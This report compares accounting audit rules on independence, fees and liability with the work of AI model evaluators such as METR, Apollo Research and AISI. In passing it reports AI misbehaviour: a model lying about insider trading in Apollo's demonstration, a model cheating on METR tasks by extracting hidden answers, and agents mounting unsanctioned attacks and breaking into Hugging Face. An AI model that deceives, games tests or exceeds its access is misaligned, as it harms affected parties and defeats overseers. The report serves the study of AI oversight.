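# Professional liability, independence rules and standards of care for AI auditors and model evaluators

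## Auditors, evaluators and what their reports say

Some companies that build advanced AI models let outsiders examine their work before or after releasing a model. An AI auditor checks the company's controls, practices or claims against stated criteria, for example whether it followed its own security policy. A model evaluator tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as how often it deceives users, and reports the results. In this report, "assessor" means either one where the difference does not matter, and "developer" means the company being assessed.

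Accountants have done comparable work on company accounts for more than a century, and many rules now govern it. The rules limit a firm's ties to its client (independence), set how carefully it must work (the standard of care) and determine who can recover money from it after a mistake (liability). Model evaluators have no equivalent set of duties, although regulators, customers and insurers may act on what they publish. How much this matters depends on how much each duty adds to a report's value.

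Every assessment involves a developer, an assessor and a relying party, meaning anyone who acts on the report without having commissioned it. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, calls them the responsible party, the practitioner and the users. It treats the relationship between them as one of five elements of any assurance engagement, a job in which an accountant gathers evidence and states a conclusion so that others can have more confidence in some information. Either the responsible party or the users may hire the practitioner.

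ICAEW advises that when the responsible party plans to put the report on its website, the practitioner should accept the job only if a typical user, such as "investors", is identifiable. The practitioner cannot know who will read such a report and, without a typical user, may be unable to tell whether the criteria suit the readers. AI evaluators would find it hard to identify a typical user, because they routinely publish on the open web and their readers range from government departments to people choosing a chatbot.

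### From engagement letter to signed opinion

Accounting firms are best known for auditing financial statements. For almost anything else they examine, from carbon emissions to computer controls, the international standard is ISAE 3000, which the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) reproduces with small local changes.

Many of the requirements apply before any testing begins. A firm may accept the work only if it has no reason to expect a breach of the ethics rules, including those on independence, and its team has the necessary skills. The firm and client must agree the terms in an engagement letter. The benchmarks for the judgement, called criteria, must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the intended users. The firm must also expect to get the evidence it needs. If the client proposes limits so tight that the firm could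 not reach a conclusion, the firm must decline the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it to go ahead.

The team then plans its tests with what accountants call professional skepticism, a questioning attitude that is alert to signs of misstatement. It weighs the quantity and quality of the evidence, and must consider what contradicts the client's account as well as what supports it. It asks the client to confirm in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. The team keeps a file that would let an experienced outsider work out what it did, what it found and why it reached its conclusions, and it may not discard anything from the completed file until the retention period ends.

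At the end the firm signs and dates a written report. Its conclusion can be clean, qualified (the firm approves the information "except for" some matter) or adverse, or the firm can disclaim, stating that it is unable to reach a conclusion. The PCAOB's *AS 3105* lays out similar options for audits of listed companies in the United States. A firm that skipped the preconditions is not allowed to mention ISAE 3000 in its report, so a reader who sees the standard named can infer that the preconditions should have been met.

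An assurance engagement provides either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the firm gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and states that the information is correct in all material respects. An error is material if it is important enough to affect a reader's decisions. For limited assurance, the firm does less work, accepts a higher risk of a wrong conclusion, and states only that nothing has come to its attention to suggest a material error.

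Usually the client makes a claim and the accountant checks it. The AICPA's *Attest Engagements* (2016), an older American text, defines such a claim, or assertion, as any declaration about whether the subject matter conforms to the chosen criteria. American rules now also allow a direct examination. According to CPA Practice Advisor (2020), the client need not measure anything or put a claim in writing, though it must still acknowledge responsibility for the subject matter, and the accountant does the measuring. A model evaluator does similar work, so the structure of accounting rules does not prevent a firm from signing an opinion on a model's abilities. The difficulty is that the firm would need agreed benchmarks for what counts as a dangerous ability and an adequate test of it.

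Six kinds of body set and enforce the rules, four of them in the United States and two internationally:

- The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's association, writes the standards for audits of unlisted companies and for much other assurance work; it put out a draft revision of the latter on 26 February 2026, the subject of RSM's *Response Template for Exposure Draft of Proposed SSAE* (2026).
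- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, regulates listed companies and can discipline the accountants who audit them.
- The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation under SEC supervision, registers, inspects and disciplines the firms that audit listed companies.
- State boards of accountancy license accountants and can take the licence away.
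- The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international standards, ISAE 3000 among them.
- The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes the profession's international ethics code, including its independence rules.

### How evaluators get to test a model

Model evaluators have no common sequence of this kind. Most outside assessment uses only public information and products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal whose more than forty authors include staff of two leading evaluators, METR and Apollo Research. When developers do give access to non-public material, they typically do so under custom contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

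An assessor can also test a system without the developer's consent. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), Deb Raji, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, described how civil society groups, journalists and academics do this without a contract. Some companies had responded with lawsuits or anti-hacking charges. A contract gives the assessor access, but it also gives the developer a say in the assessment. Evaluators of the most advanced models have mostly accepted that condition, because a public product's safeguards hide part of what the model can do.

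METR, a nonprofit research organization, mainly tests how well models work on their own. For METR's 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, OpenAI supplied the finished model and a second version that METR calls "railfree". It also supplied the model's raw chain of thought (the text a model produces while working towards an answer) and answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. METR published its results in a post on its website.

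Apollo Research studies whether models deceive. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) summarizes one Apollo demonstration, in which a language model managed a fictional company's share portfolio. Apollo told the model that insider trading was illegal, put it under pressure with news of looming bankruptcy and then gave it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time, and frequently lied about it when its simulated manager asked. Apollo published a technical report, and AISI, which had partnered with Apollo, added that the demonstration was a single example and supported no conclusion about how likely such behaviour is in real use. The result is a finding in the strict sense, meaning a reported result with no formal conclusion about anything beyond the test.

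AISI, now called the AI Security Institute, is the UK government's evaluator. It picks models by their estimated risk, using proxies such as training compute, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are among the companies that have worked with it on testing. Under its 2024 terms, AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential, aims to publish only a selection of results, does not set out to designate any system "safe", offers its feedback without warranties of accuracy, and leaves the release decision to the developer. It also describes itself as a supplementary layer of oversight, not a regulator. It has since published a good deal, including findings embarrassing to a developer and to AISI itself. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) introduced an overview of two years of testing. On 28 September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain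 attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It has also published an incident report on unsanctioned agent behaviour in one of its own tests.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and also works by agreement with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and MeriTalk reported that CAISI has since renegotiated those deals to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) records that the newer agreements cover tests before and after release, and that developers may hand over models with reduced or no safeguards.

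It is unclear how much of this work the public will see. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* gives the center's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and describes a chemistry test that the center developed with Scale AI and that Scale published. But according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, the center has stopped releasing its own assessments and has no permanent head. Head Topics is a news aggregator, so the claim deserves some caution. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August and had not released it. Accountants must make sure that intended users can see the criteria, but readers of a CAISI result may not be able to see them.

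### Two reports side by side

The PCAOB's *AS 3101* contains a model of the clean audit report that shareholders of an American listed company receive. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 26 June 2026, is worth reading alongside it because METR is unusually frank about what it could not establish.

METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model kept cheating, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If METR counted cheating as failure, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counted cheating as success, the estimate was over 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. If it excluded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

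| | Clean audit opinion (PCAOB model text) | GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation (METR) |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Shareholders and board of the named company | Anyone; a public post |
| Subject | Management's financial statements for stated dates | The abilities of one model, chiefly in software and AI research |
| Conclusion | "In our opinion", the statements "present fairly, in all material respects" | METR does "not believe" the model would enable fully automated AI research, or meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement |
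| Yardstick | A named accounting framework | A threshold written by OpenAI |
| Method | PCAOB standards | METR's own task suite and scoring rules |
| Confidence | Reasonable assurance | No single figure is "a robust measurement" |
| Independence | Securities law, SEC rules and PCAOB rules require it | METR calls the work independent; OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post |
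| Responsibility | The firm declares a reasonable basis for its opinion, and signs | Readers should not treat the work as "robust formal oversight" |

In its opinion, the accounting firm states that the financial statements for given dates contain no material error under a given framework, which a reader can check later. This is not a guarantee, because reasonable assurance leaves some risk of error, the firm examines evidence "on a test basis", and management remains responsible for the statements. But the firm also states that it followed a named body of rules, and anyone who obtains its audit file can check its work against those rules.

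METR states its conclusion as a belief and gives its reasons. Because the time-horizon figures were unusable, it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-run trend in AI abilities. An accounting firm whose main test failed this way would have to find other evidence or, failing that, qualify its conclusion, disclaim a conclusion or withdraw. METR's approach arguably serves a technical reader better than a disclaimer would, since it gives all three numbers, the reason to distrust them and a best guess. But it does not commit METR to having done enough work to support that guess, because no outside standard defines how much is enough.

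An evaluator's conclusion can also address a different claim from the developer's. OpenAI claimed at launch that no GPT-5.6 model reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement. METR's conclusion concerns Critical, the tier above High. A model could reach High but not Critical, so METR did not confirm OpenAI's claim, and it never wrote that it had. Someone who reads the two documents quickly could easily think METR had confirmed it. An audit opinion leaves less room for that mistake, because the firm must identify each statement it audited.

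METR discloses more about its independence than most. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone after the review. It also writes that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. The PCAOB's sample report contains no comparable statement.

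METR's warning about formal oversight would be out of place in an audit report. When an audit firm describes the hardest judgements it had to make, AS 3101 bars language that readers could take as disclaiming or minimizing its responsibility for the opinion. METR includes its disclaimer deliberately, explaining that it wants to try out third-party evaluation "without the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship". That choice is defensible while methods are this unsettled, but it leaves relying parties with a careful account that METR has told them not to rely on for accountability.

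Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 201*, accountants can also issue a report without an opinion. They carry out agreed-upon procedures, a list of checks settled in advance with particular readers, and report only the procedures and findings. Those readers take responsibility for whether the checks were sufficient, and the report must state that nobody else may use it. METR's post resembles this kind of report in content, but evaluators who give no opinion publish to everyone.

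### Contract, negligence and the four things to prove

Two branches of law decide whether a disappointed reader can recover money. One is contract law, under which courts enforce agreements between the people who made them. An engagement letter is a contract, so a client can sue its accounting firm for breaking the terms. METR's nondisclosure agreement with OpenAI is also a contract, and the obligation METR describes is owed to OpenAI. People who rely on a report are normally not parties to either agreement.

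Someone who has no contract with the auditor usually sues for negligence, which covers harm caused by carelessness, and must prove four things. Suppose a bank lends to a company after reading its audited accounts, the accounts turn out to include invented sales, and the company collapses.

1. Duty: the firm owed a legal obligation of care to the bank, and not only to its client.
2. Breach: the firm's work fell below the standard of care, the level of skill and diligence that the law expects of a competent auditor. Missing a fraud does not prove this, since a careful auditor can miss one.
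3. Causation: the bank would have acted differently had the firm done its work properly. A bank that had already decided to lend, or never opened the accounts, fails here.
4. Loss: the bank lost money, in an amount it can show.

The bank must prove all four. Duty is often the hardest for a relying party to prove, because a published report can reach any number of people and courts have hesitated to hold its author liable to all of them.

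## What independence requires

Accountants consider an assessor independent in fact if it weighs the evidence without bias, and independent in appearance if it has no ties that would lead a reasonable observer to doubt its impartiality. Nobody can inspect an assessor's state of mind, and people with a stake in a result often sincerely believe they are being fair. Regulators therefore write most of their rules about visible ties, such as who pays, who owns shares and who used to work where. These rules exclude some honest people and miss biased assessors whose ties aren't visible.

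The SEC will not accept an auditor if "a reasonable investor with knowledge of all relevant facts and circumstances" would conclude that it could not be impartial, and IESBA's ethics code contains a similar test. Readers of an AI evaluation often lack the facts to apply such a test to the evaluator, because the contracts are rarely public and, according to Brundage and colleagues, sometimes even the evaluator's name is undisclosed.

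### Five threats

IESBA lists five ways in which an accountant's independence can come under threat. Each has a counterpart in AI evaluation.

- Self-interest: the assessor stands to gain or lose from the result. A former OpenAI engineer who now works for an evaluator may still hold OpenAI shares, and a report that delays a release could lower their value.
- Self-review: the assessor judges something it helped to make. In 2023 METR promoted responsible scaling policies, under which a developer commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. It now reviews the risk reports that Anthropic writes under a policy of that kind.
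- Advocacy: the assessor promotes the client's position. CAISI tests American models, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department also gave it the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".
- Familiarity: the assessor has worked so closely with the client, or for so long, that it becomes too trusting. In November 2026 Apollo Research described a pilot in which six evaluators work across OpenAI's training, testing and internal use of models for four months.
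- Intimidation: someone puts pressure on the assessor, or the assessor expects them to. A developer could hint that an evaluator will not see the next model early if an embarrassing paragraph stays in the report.

An accountant who identifies a threat to independence must judge how serious it is, then remove the cause, apply a safeguard such as review by an uninvolved colleague, or turn down the work. IESBA and the SEC ban some ties to clients outright rather than leave them to the accountant's judgement.

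### Enron and the American rules

Many of the American bans date from the collapse of Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen had also done internal audit work for Enron, and several former Andersen staff held senior finance jobs there. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

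*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) attributes Andersen's failure to financial dependence, with the firm looking the other way to avoid upsetting a valuable client. That seems right, but the dependence would not have shown up in the firm's totals, because Enron's $52 million in fees was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion. In February 2001 Andersen partners discussed whether Enron's fees, which they thought might reach $100 million a year, could look like an independence problem, and concluded that the kind of fee mattered more than the amount. The pressure fell on the Houston office and on the partners who ran the account.

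Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bans the auditor of a listed company from selling it bookkeeping, financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work, internal auditing, management or personnel services, investment banking, legal services, or expert services unrelated to the audit. An auditor who provides these services ends up checking its own work, acting as the client's manager or arguing the client's case. The auditor may sell the client some other services, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them in advance. This committee of outside directors also hires the auditor and sets its pay, so the managers whose accounts are being audited don't make those decisions.

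The SEC's detailed independence rule, Rule 2-01, covers these services and several other ties:

- The firm, the audit team, certain of their colleagues and the immediate families of all these people may not own any shares in the client directly, however few.
- The firm may not charge a contingent fee, meaning one that depends on the result.
- The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must hand over after five years and stay away for another five. The firm itself can keep the client indefinitely.
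- If a member of the audit team takes a job overseeing the client's financial reporting, the firm loses its independence unless about a year has passed since that person worked on the audit. This is the cooling-off period.
- People who move the other way, from the client to the firm, may not work on the audit of any period in which the client employed them.

These rules have force because listed companies need an independent audit. If the SEC decides that the auditor was not independent, the company has not met its filing obligations and may have to pay another firm to repeat the work. Some newer state laws contain independence clauses for AI auditors, but in general no authority can reject a model evaluation because the evaluator was not independent.

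Rule 2-01 does not limit fee dependence, the share of a firm's income that comes from one client. For listed companies and other clients of wide public interest, such as banks, IESBA sets a threshold of 15% of the firm's total fees. After two consecutive years above that, an accountant from outside the firm must review the audit, and after five the firm must resign, with a narrow exception. For other audit clients, the threshold is 30% for five years. IESBA sets no percentage for most assurance work outside financial audits, so even an accounting firm that signed an opinion on an AI developer's claims might face no fixed limit, though it would still have to address the threat to its independence.

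### Who pays the evaluators

METR would easily satisfy the rules on fees. It relies on donations and does not accept compensation for its risk assessments. It raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to mid-August 2026. A small part of its income comes from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees advanced models.

METR has also become stricter about individual donors. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in the undated *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR would accept donations from AI company employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as their gifts stayed below half of its funding. METR now accepts no donations made by frontier-company employees or at their direction.

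METR accepts free tokens, the units of text by which developers measure and sell use of their models. It calls the amount "significant" and uses the tokens for "evaluations, research, and engineering". Barnes listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives, and added that several companies provided it for research even when METR was not evaluating anything of theirs.

Accounting rules would treat METR's uses of free tokens differently. Tokens that METR spends on testing a developer's model resemble access to a client's ledgers, which auditors are not expected to pay for. Tokens for METR's general research and engineering look more like a gift. IESBA forbids auditors to accept gifts from a client unless the value is trivial, and by METR's own description the value of these tokens is not trivial. An accountant in METR's position would have to pay for them or refuse them.

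According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market rate. It refuses work where payment depends on the outcome, and it takes no other grants or investments from organizations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. These terms are close to an accounting firm's. They satisfy the ban on contingent fees and partly meet the rule on share ownership, because they stop a developer from owning part of Apollo. Apollo's published norms do not limit the share of its income that can come from one client.

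In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that commits to a stated public mission. It raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y, and philanthropy still supports its governance work and some of its research. To protect the mission, Apollo reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress. The arrangement is a useful safeguard against pressure from investors, but it does less to protect against pressure from customers, because a mission director who wants Apollo to grow so that it can make more models safer also has a reason to keep its clients happy.

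Taxpayers fund AISI and CAISI, so neither depends on fees from the companies it tests, but both face political conflicts of interest. The British government wants AI companies to invest in the country, and it signed a memorandum on cooperation with Anthropic in February 2025. CAISI belongs to a department whose purpose is to promote American business, so a finding that a leading American model is dangerous would be awkward for the department even if it had no financial tie to the developer. The accounting rules concentrate on private ties and contain little that addresses political conflicts.

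AISI is also one of METR's listed donors, and the two work together as partners. This is not improper, and it may well make METR less dependent on anyone else. But when the two reach the same view of a model, a reader should not count them as two wholly separate checks.

### Five clients and a 15% limit

A ceiling on fee dependence is harder to meet in AI than in accounting, because very few companies build the most advanced models. Suppose an evaluator's only income is equal fees from five developers. Each developer then supplies 20% of that income. Under a 15% limit, the five together could supply at most 75%, so at least 25% would have to come from elsewhere. If each developer pays $2 million, the evaluator needs at least $3.33 million from other sources, for a total income of $13.33 million.

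If *n* developers pay an evaluator equal fees and no client may supply more than a share *L* of its income, at least 1 − *nL* of that income must come from other sources. Brundage and colleagues note that regulators elsewhere typically set the limit at 10% or 15%.

| Equal developer clients | Share of each, with no other income | Other income needed under a 15% limit | Other income needed under a 10% limit |
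|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 55% | 70% |
| 5 | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| 7 | 14.3% | none | 30% |
| 10 | 10% | none | none |

Unequal fees make the limit harder to meet. If one of the five developers paid $4 million and the others $1.5 million each, the total would still be $10 million, but the largest client would supply 40% of it. The evaluator would need another $16.7 million from other sources to bring that share down to 15%.

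Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit than other industries. They also point out that an audit firm could stay below a limit by serving companies outside the frontier or by doing other kinds of work. But a higher limit allows more of the dependence it is meant to prevent, and other kinds of work can create conflicts of interest, as consulting did for Andersen.

A client's share also depends on what counts as income. IESBA divides a client's fees by the firm's total fees, so donations and investors' capital would not reduce the client's share. Free tokens would not count as fees either. If an evaluator received $2 million worth of tokens from one developer and $10 million in donations from other sources, its fee dependence by this measure would be zero. If the tokens counted as income, the developer would be supplying 16.7% of the evaluator's resources, which is above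 the 15% line.

A limit on how much one client pays also leaves that client free to choose its assessor. Brundage and colleagues think it is not enough to stop payment from depending on results, because an assessor may still expect future work to depend on them. They want research on other payment models, with progress by the end of 2026. Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. At 2025 spending levels, that came to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An assessor could then receive all of its income from the fund and still be more independent than the evaluator with five clients, provided that the developers did not control the fund. Accounting research has a good deal of evidence on how far payment by the assessed company biases reports.

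### Selling tools to the companies one tests

Apollo's move into products raises the problem that Sarbanes-Oxley addressed by banning certain services. Apollo is building tools to observe and control AI coding agents, and is giving priority to companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents. It also evaluates frontier developers' models. If a developer installed Apollo's monitor and later hired Apollo to assess how well the monitor would catch a misbehaving agent, Apollo would be grading its own product, and a poor grade would cost it sales.

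Apollo has not announced a case like this, and its researchers could evaluate a model's tendency to deceive without touching the monitor. Its separate product team also helps. But an accounting firm that had designed a client's financial information systems would not be allowed to keep the audit by assigning the two jobs to different teams. The argument for tolerating the overlap in AI is that the people who know how models deceive are also best able to build a monitor, and there are not many of them.

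METR's work inside companies is a milder case. In 2026 METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its AI agents. Later, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, did the same at OpenAI. METR reported new vulnerabilities both times. Auditors routinely tell clients about weak controls, which is different from designing the repair. METR would compromise its independence if it wrote the fix and then certified the result.

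### Shares, job moves and desks inside the company

Many people who can test an advanced model have worked for a company that builds one, and these companies often pay staff partly in shares. Apollo recuses anyone with a financial interest in a company from the evaluation of that company. METR promises to mitigate conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

Brundage and colleagues would allow more than Apollo does. Their January 2026 proposal would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company under audit and require them to disclose indirect conflicts. Everyone else on the audit could hold shares if they disclosed them, because excluding every expert with equity could leave too few people to do the work. Private companies add to the shortage because their former employees often cannot sell their shares at short notice. The proposal does not settle how to treat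 indirect holdings, such as an index fund that owns shares in a company that owns part of a developer.

The proposal's weak point is its assumption that the lead auditor has the most influence. That may hold in a financial audit, where the lead partner settles the hardest judgements. But the result of a model evaluation can depend on how hard one specialist worked to draw out a dangerous ability. Under this proposal that specialist could own shares in the developer, and the lead auditor might not be able to tell whether the model lacked the ability or the specialist made too little effort to find it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a lead auditor could serve as a front for a subcontractor with a conflict of interest, and suggest that the lead should sign the findings. Signing gives the lead a reason to check the specialist's work, but not the skill to do so. Apollo's recusal rule is better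 on this point, at least where the assessor has enough staff to follow it.

Job moves are harder to police than shareholdings. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be agreeable now, and developers can pay much more. Barnes said METR competes directly with AI companies for talent. Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of interests and cooling-off periods for people who move between assessors and developers. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, they would let a developer's recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. Apollo's published norms include no cooling-off period.

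General public-service rules cover government evaluators. American law makes it a crime for federal employees to work on matters in which they have a financial interest, though it allows waivers and exempts small holdings. For up to two years after leaving, British civil servants may need permission to take an outside job. On paper, AISI and CAISI have tighter controls on their staff than nonprofit or commercial evaluators, although those controls were not written for AI testing.

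Partner rotation does not transfer well to AI evaluation because it assumes that a firm has other partners who could do the job equally well, and an evaluator may have only a few people who understand a developer's systems. Koivula and Tlaie still want assessors that work with a single company to rotate after a set period. They cite the United Kingdom's rules for listed companies, which require the audit firm itself to eventually give up the client.

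The field is moving towards closer contact between evaluators and developers. In September 2026 Apollo Research argued for embedded evaluators, outside staff who have the same access as a developer's employees. Its case rests on an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Apollo, testing the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. This strong argument conflicts with accountants' experience that familiarity can weaken independence. Auditors do spend months at a client's offices, so proximity alone does not disqualify an assessor. But accounting firms combine it with rotation, cooling-off periods and review by a second partner from outside the audit team, whereas evaluators are adopting proximity before such safeguards.

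### Who reads the report first

METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. It negotiated better terms for a broader exercise the same year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could run without human knowledge or permission. The four companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made small edits for accuracy or to add information.

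The companies kept other rights. Each could redact or anonymize its non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that this judgment was subjective and that some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note. A company could also withdraw before approving the release of its information, and readers would not have learned that it had taken part.

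METR disclosed that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It attributes these choices partly to its need for good working relationships, and it stands by its conclusions. A financial auditor may also drop a claim that it cannot defend, but the accounting codes treat concern for the client relationship as a threat that safeguards exist to counter. An audit partner who gave that concern as a reason for softening a report would be admitting a breach.

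Showing a company a draft does not in itself breach independence, since auditors discuss their findings with clients before they sign. To limit the risk, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting the company correct errors and respond at fixed points, recording its objections, and including them in the final record where appropriate.

Confidentiality can also weaken an evaluator's internal checks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model. Developers are unlikely to share unreleased models on looser terms, but this secrecy leaves fewer colleagues who can tell the team that its evaluation is too lenient. In an audit of an American listed company, a partner from outside the team must review the main judgements before the firm signs, even when the information is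 confidential.

The government evaluators disclose less about such terms, and some of UK AISI's work is also joint research. Its paper *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests from an "ongoing collaboration" with Anthropic. Such collaboration probably improves the tests, but it gives AISI a reason to stay on good terms with a company it also assesses.

### What AEF-1 demands

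The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that assess AI systems, has written a standard called AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. In their account, it requires that payment not depend on results. The evaluator must choose its own methods, including the measures, the way to draw out a behaviour and the definition of success, so that a developer cannot hire it merely to confirm a test the developer has picked. The evaluator must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Readers should be able to learn who did the work, what it covered, and what limits applied to access and publication.

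AEF-1's demands address the worst abuses, and a small evaluator could meet them immediately. They are much weaker than the SEC's Rule 2-01 because they rely on disclosure where the SEC uses bans. An evaluator that earned all its income from one developer could apparently comply by disclosing that. A developer could likewise keep its power over publication if the evaluator disclosed it. Brundage and colleagues call for cooling-off periods, public registers and restrictions on other services, using finance and information security as models rather than AEF-1.

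Disclosure suits a young field in which nobody knows the right limits yet, and it gives the reasonable observer the facts. But it helps only if readers can act on what they learn. An investor who distrusts an auditor can sell the company's shares, and the SEC can reject the audit. A member of the public who reads that a developer could veto parts of a report has no obvious way to find a better report.

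### Access as a kind of payment

Rules about fees assume that assessors fear losing money, but evaluators of unreleased models may be more concerned about losing access. METR could buy much of the computing it now gets free, at least for public models, but only OpenAI can let it test an unreleased OpenAI model. An evaluator that loses a paying client can look for another, but it can't get access to a developer's unreleased models from anyone else. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older statement of its position, METR described informal pilots with developers, said it had no formal access commitments yet, and called for evaluators to have them.

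A listed company that replaces its auditor must announce the change within four business days and report any recent disagreements over accounting. The departing auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account of the change. An AI developer can stop sharing models with an evaluator without announcing it, a freedom that METR's silent exit option made explicit. One reader commented on METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

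There is evidence on the other side. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticized a staff survey's sample size, questions and framing, and pointed out gaps in the overall argument. Anthropic continued to work with METR, which evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September and published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November. Apollo Research has also withheld approval. Its public list of assessments, *Scheming research*, records that it declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

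So an evaluator can criticize a developer and keep its access, at least when the developer wants a reputation for openness. These cases cannot show how often the threat of losing access works, because readers see the critical reports that are published but not the softened sentences or refused invitations. METR's account of the claims it left out is the best evidence that the relationship has some effect on what evaluators report, and METR takes no money from developers.

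Dependence on access therefore looks at least as serious a threat as dependence on fees, and it affects evaluators that limits on fees would not. The threat is greater for some evaluators than for others. If every developer denied them access, METR could still test public models and keep its donors, and AISI would keep its budget and could press the companies through the government it belongs to. Apollo could lose both its access and its fees. A pooled fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose would protect Apollo's income, but developers would still decide who saw their models.

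Auditors have a partial remedy when a client withholds evidence. They can qualify their opinion or disclaim one, and readers can draw their own conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse inferences in the same way when a company refuses access without adequate justification. This works only if readers can see the refusal. If a company had left METR's pilot halfway through, readers would have had nothing to draw an inference from.

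## Whether payment by the assessed company biases the report

Rules on fees are based on the assumption that an assessor who depends on a company for income will judge it too kindly. Researchers have tested that assumption outside AI, where financial auditors, credit-rating agencies and many safety inspectors are also paid by the companies they assess. People in finance call this arrangement "issuer pays" because companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them. Brundage and colleagues call it "auditee pays".

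The argument that it biases reports has four steps:

1. The developer chooses its assessor and pays for the work.
2. The assessor wants the developer to hire it again.
3. Developers prefer lenient assessors and hire them more often.
4. Reports therefore become more lenient, because assessors soften their judgements to win work or because strict assessors lose it.

Payment by the assessed company can bias published reports even if every assessor is honest. Suppose ten assessors differ in how strict they are and none of them changes their standards. If developers keep hiring the milder ones, the published reports will become milder on average.

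### How well the argument fits AI

Developers choose their assessors. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluation typically happens when a developer agrees to it or commissions and pays for it.

Payment by developers is less universal, since METR, AISI and CAISI don't depend on their fees. That could change if assessment becomes compulsory. Several American proposals rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government designates or licenses to assess AI developers. Weil (2026) points out in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that under these proposals developers would typically select and pay the IVOs that certify them.

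Assessors also have good reason to want another invitation, whether for the fees or for access to the next model.

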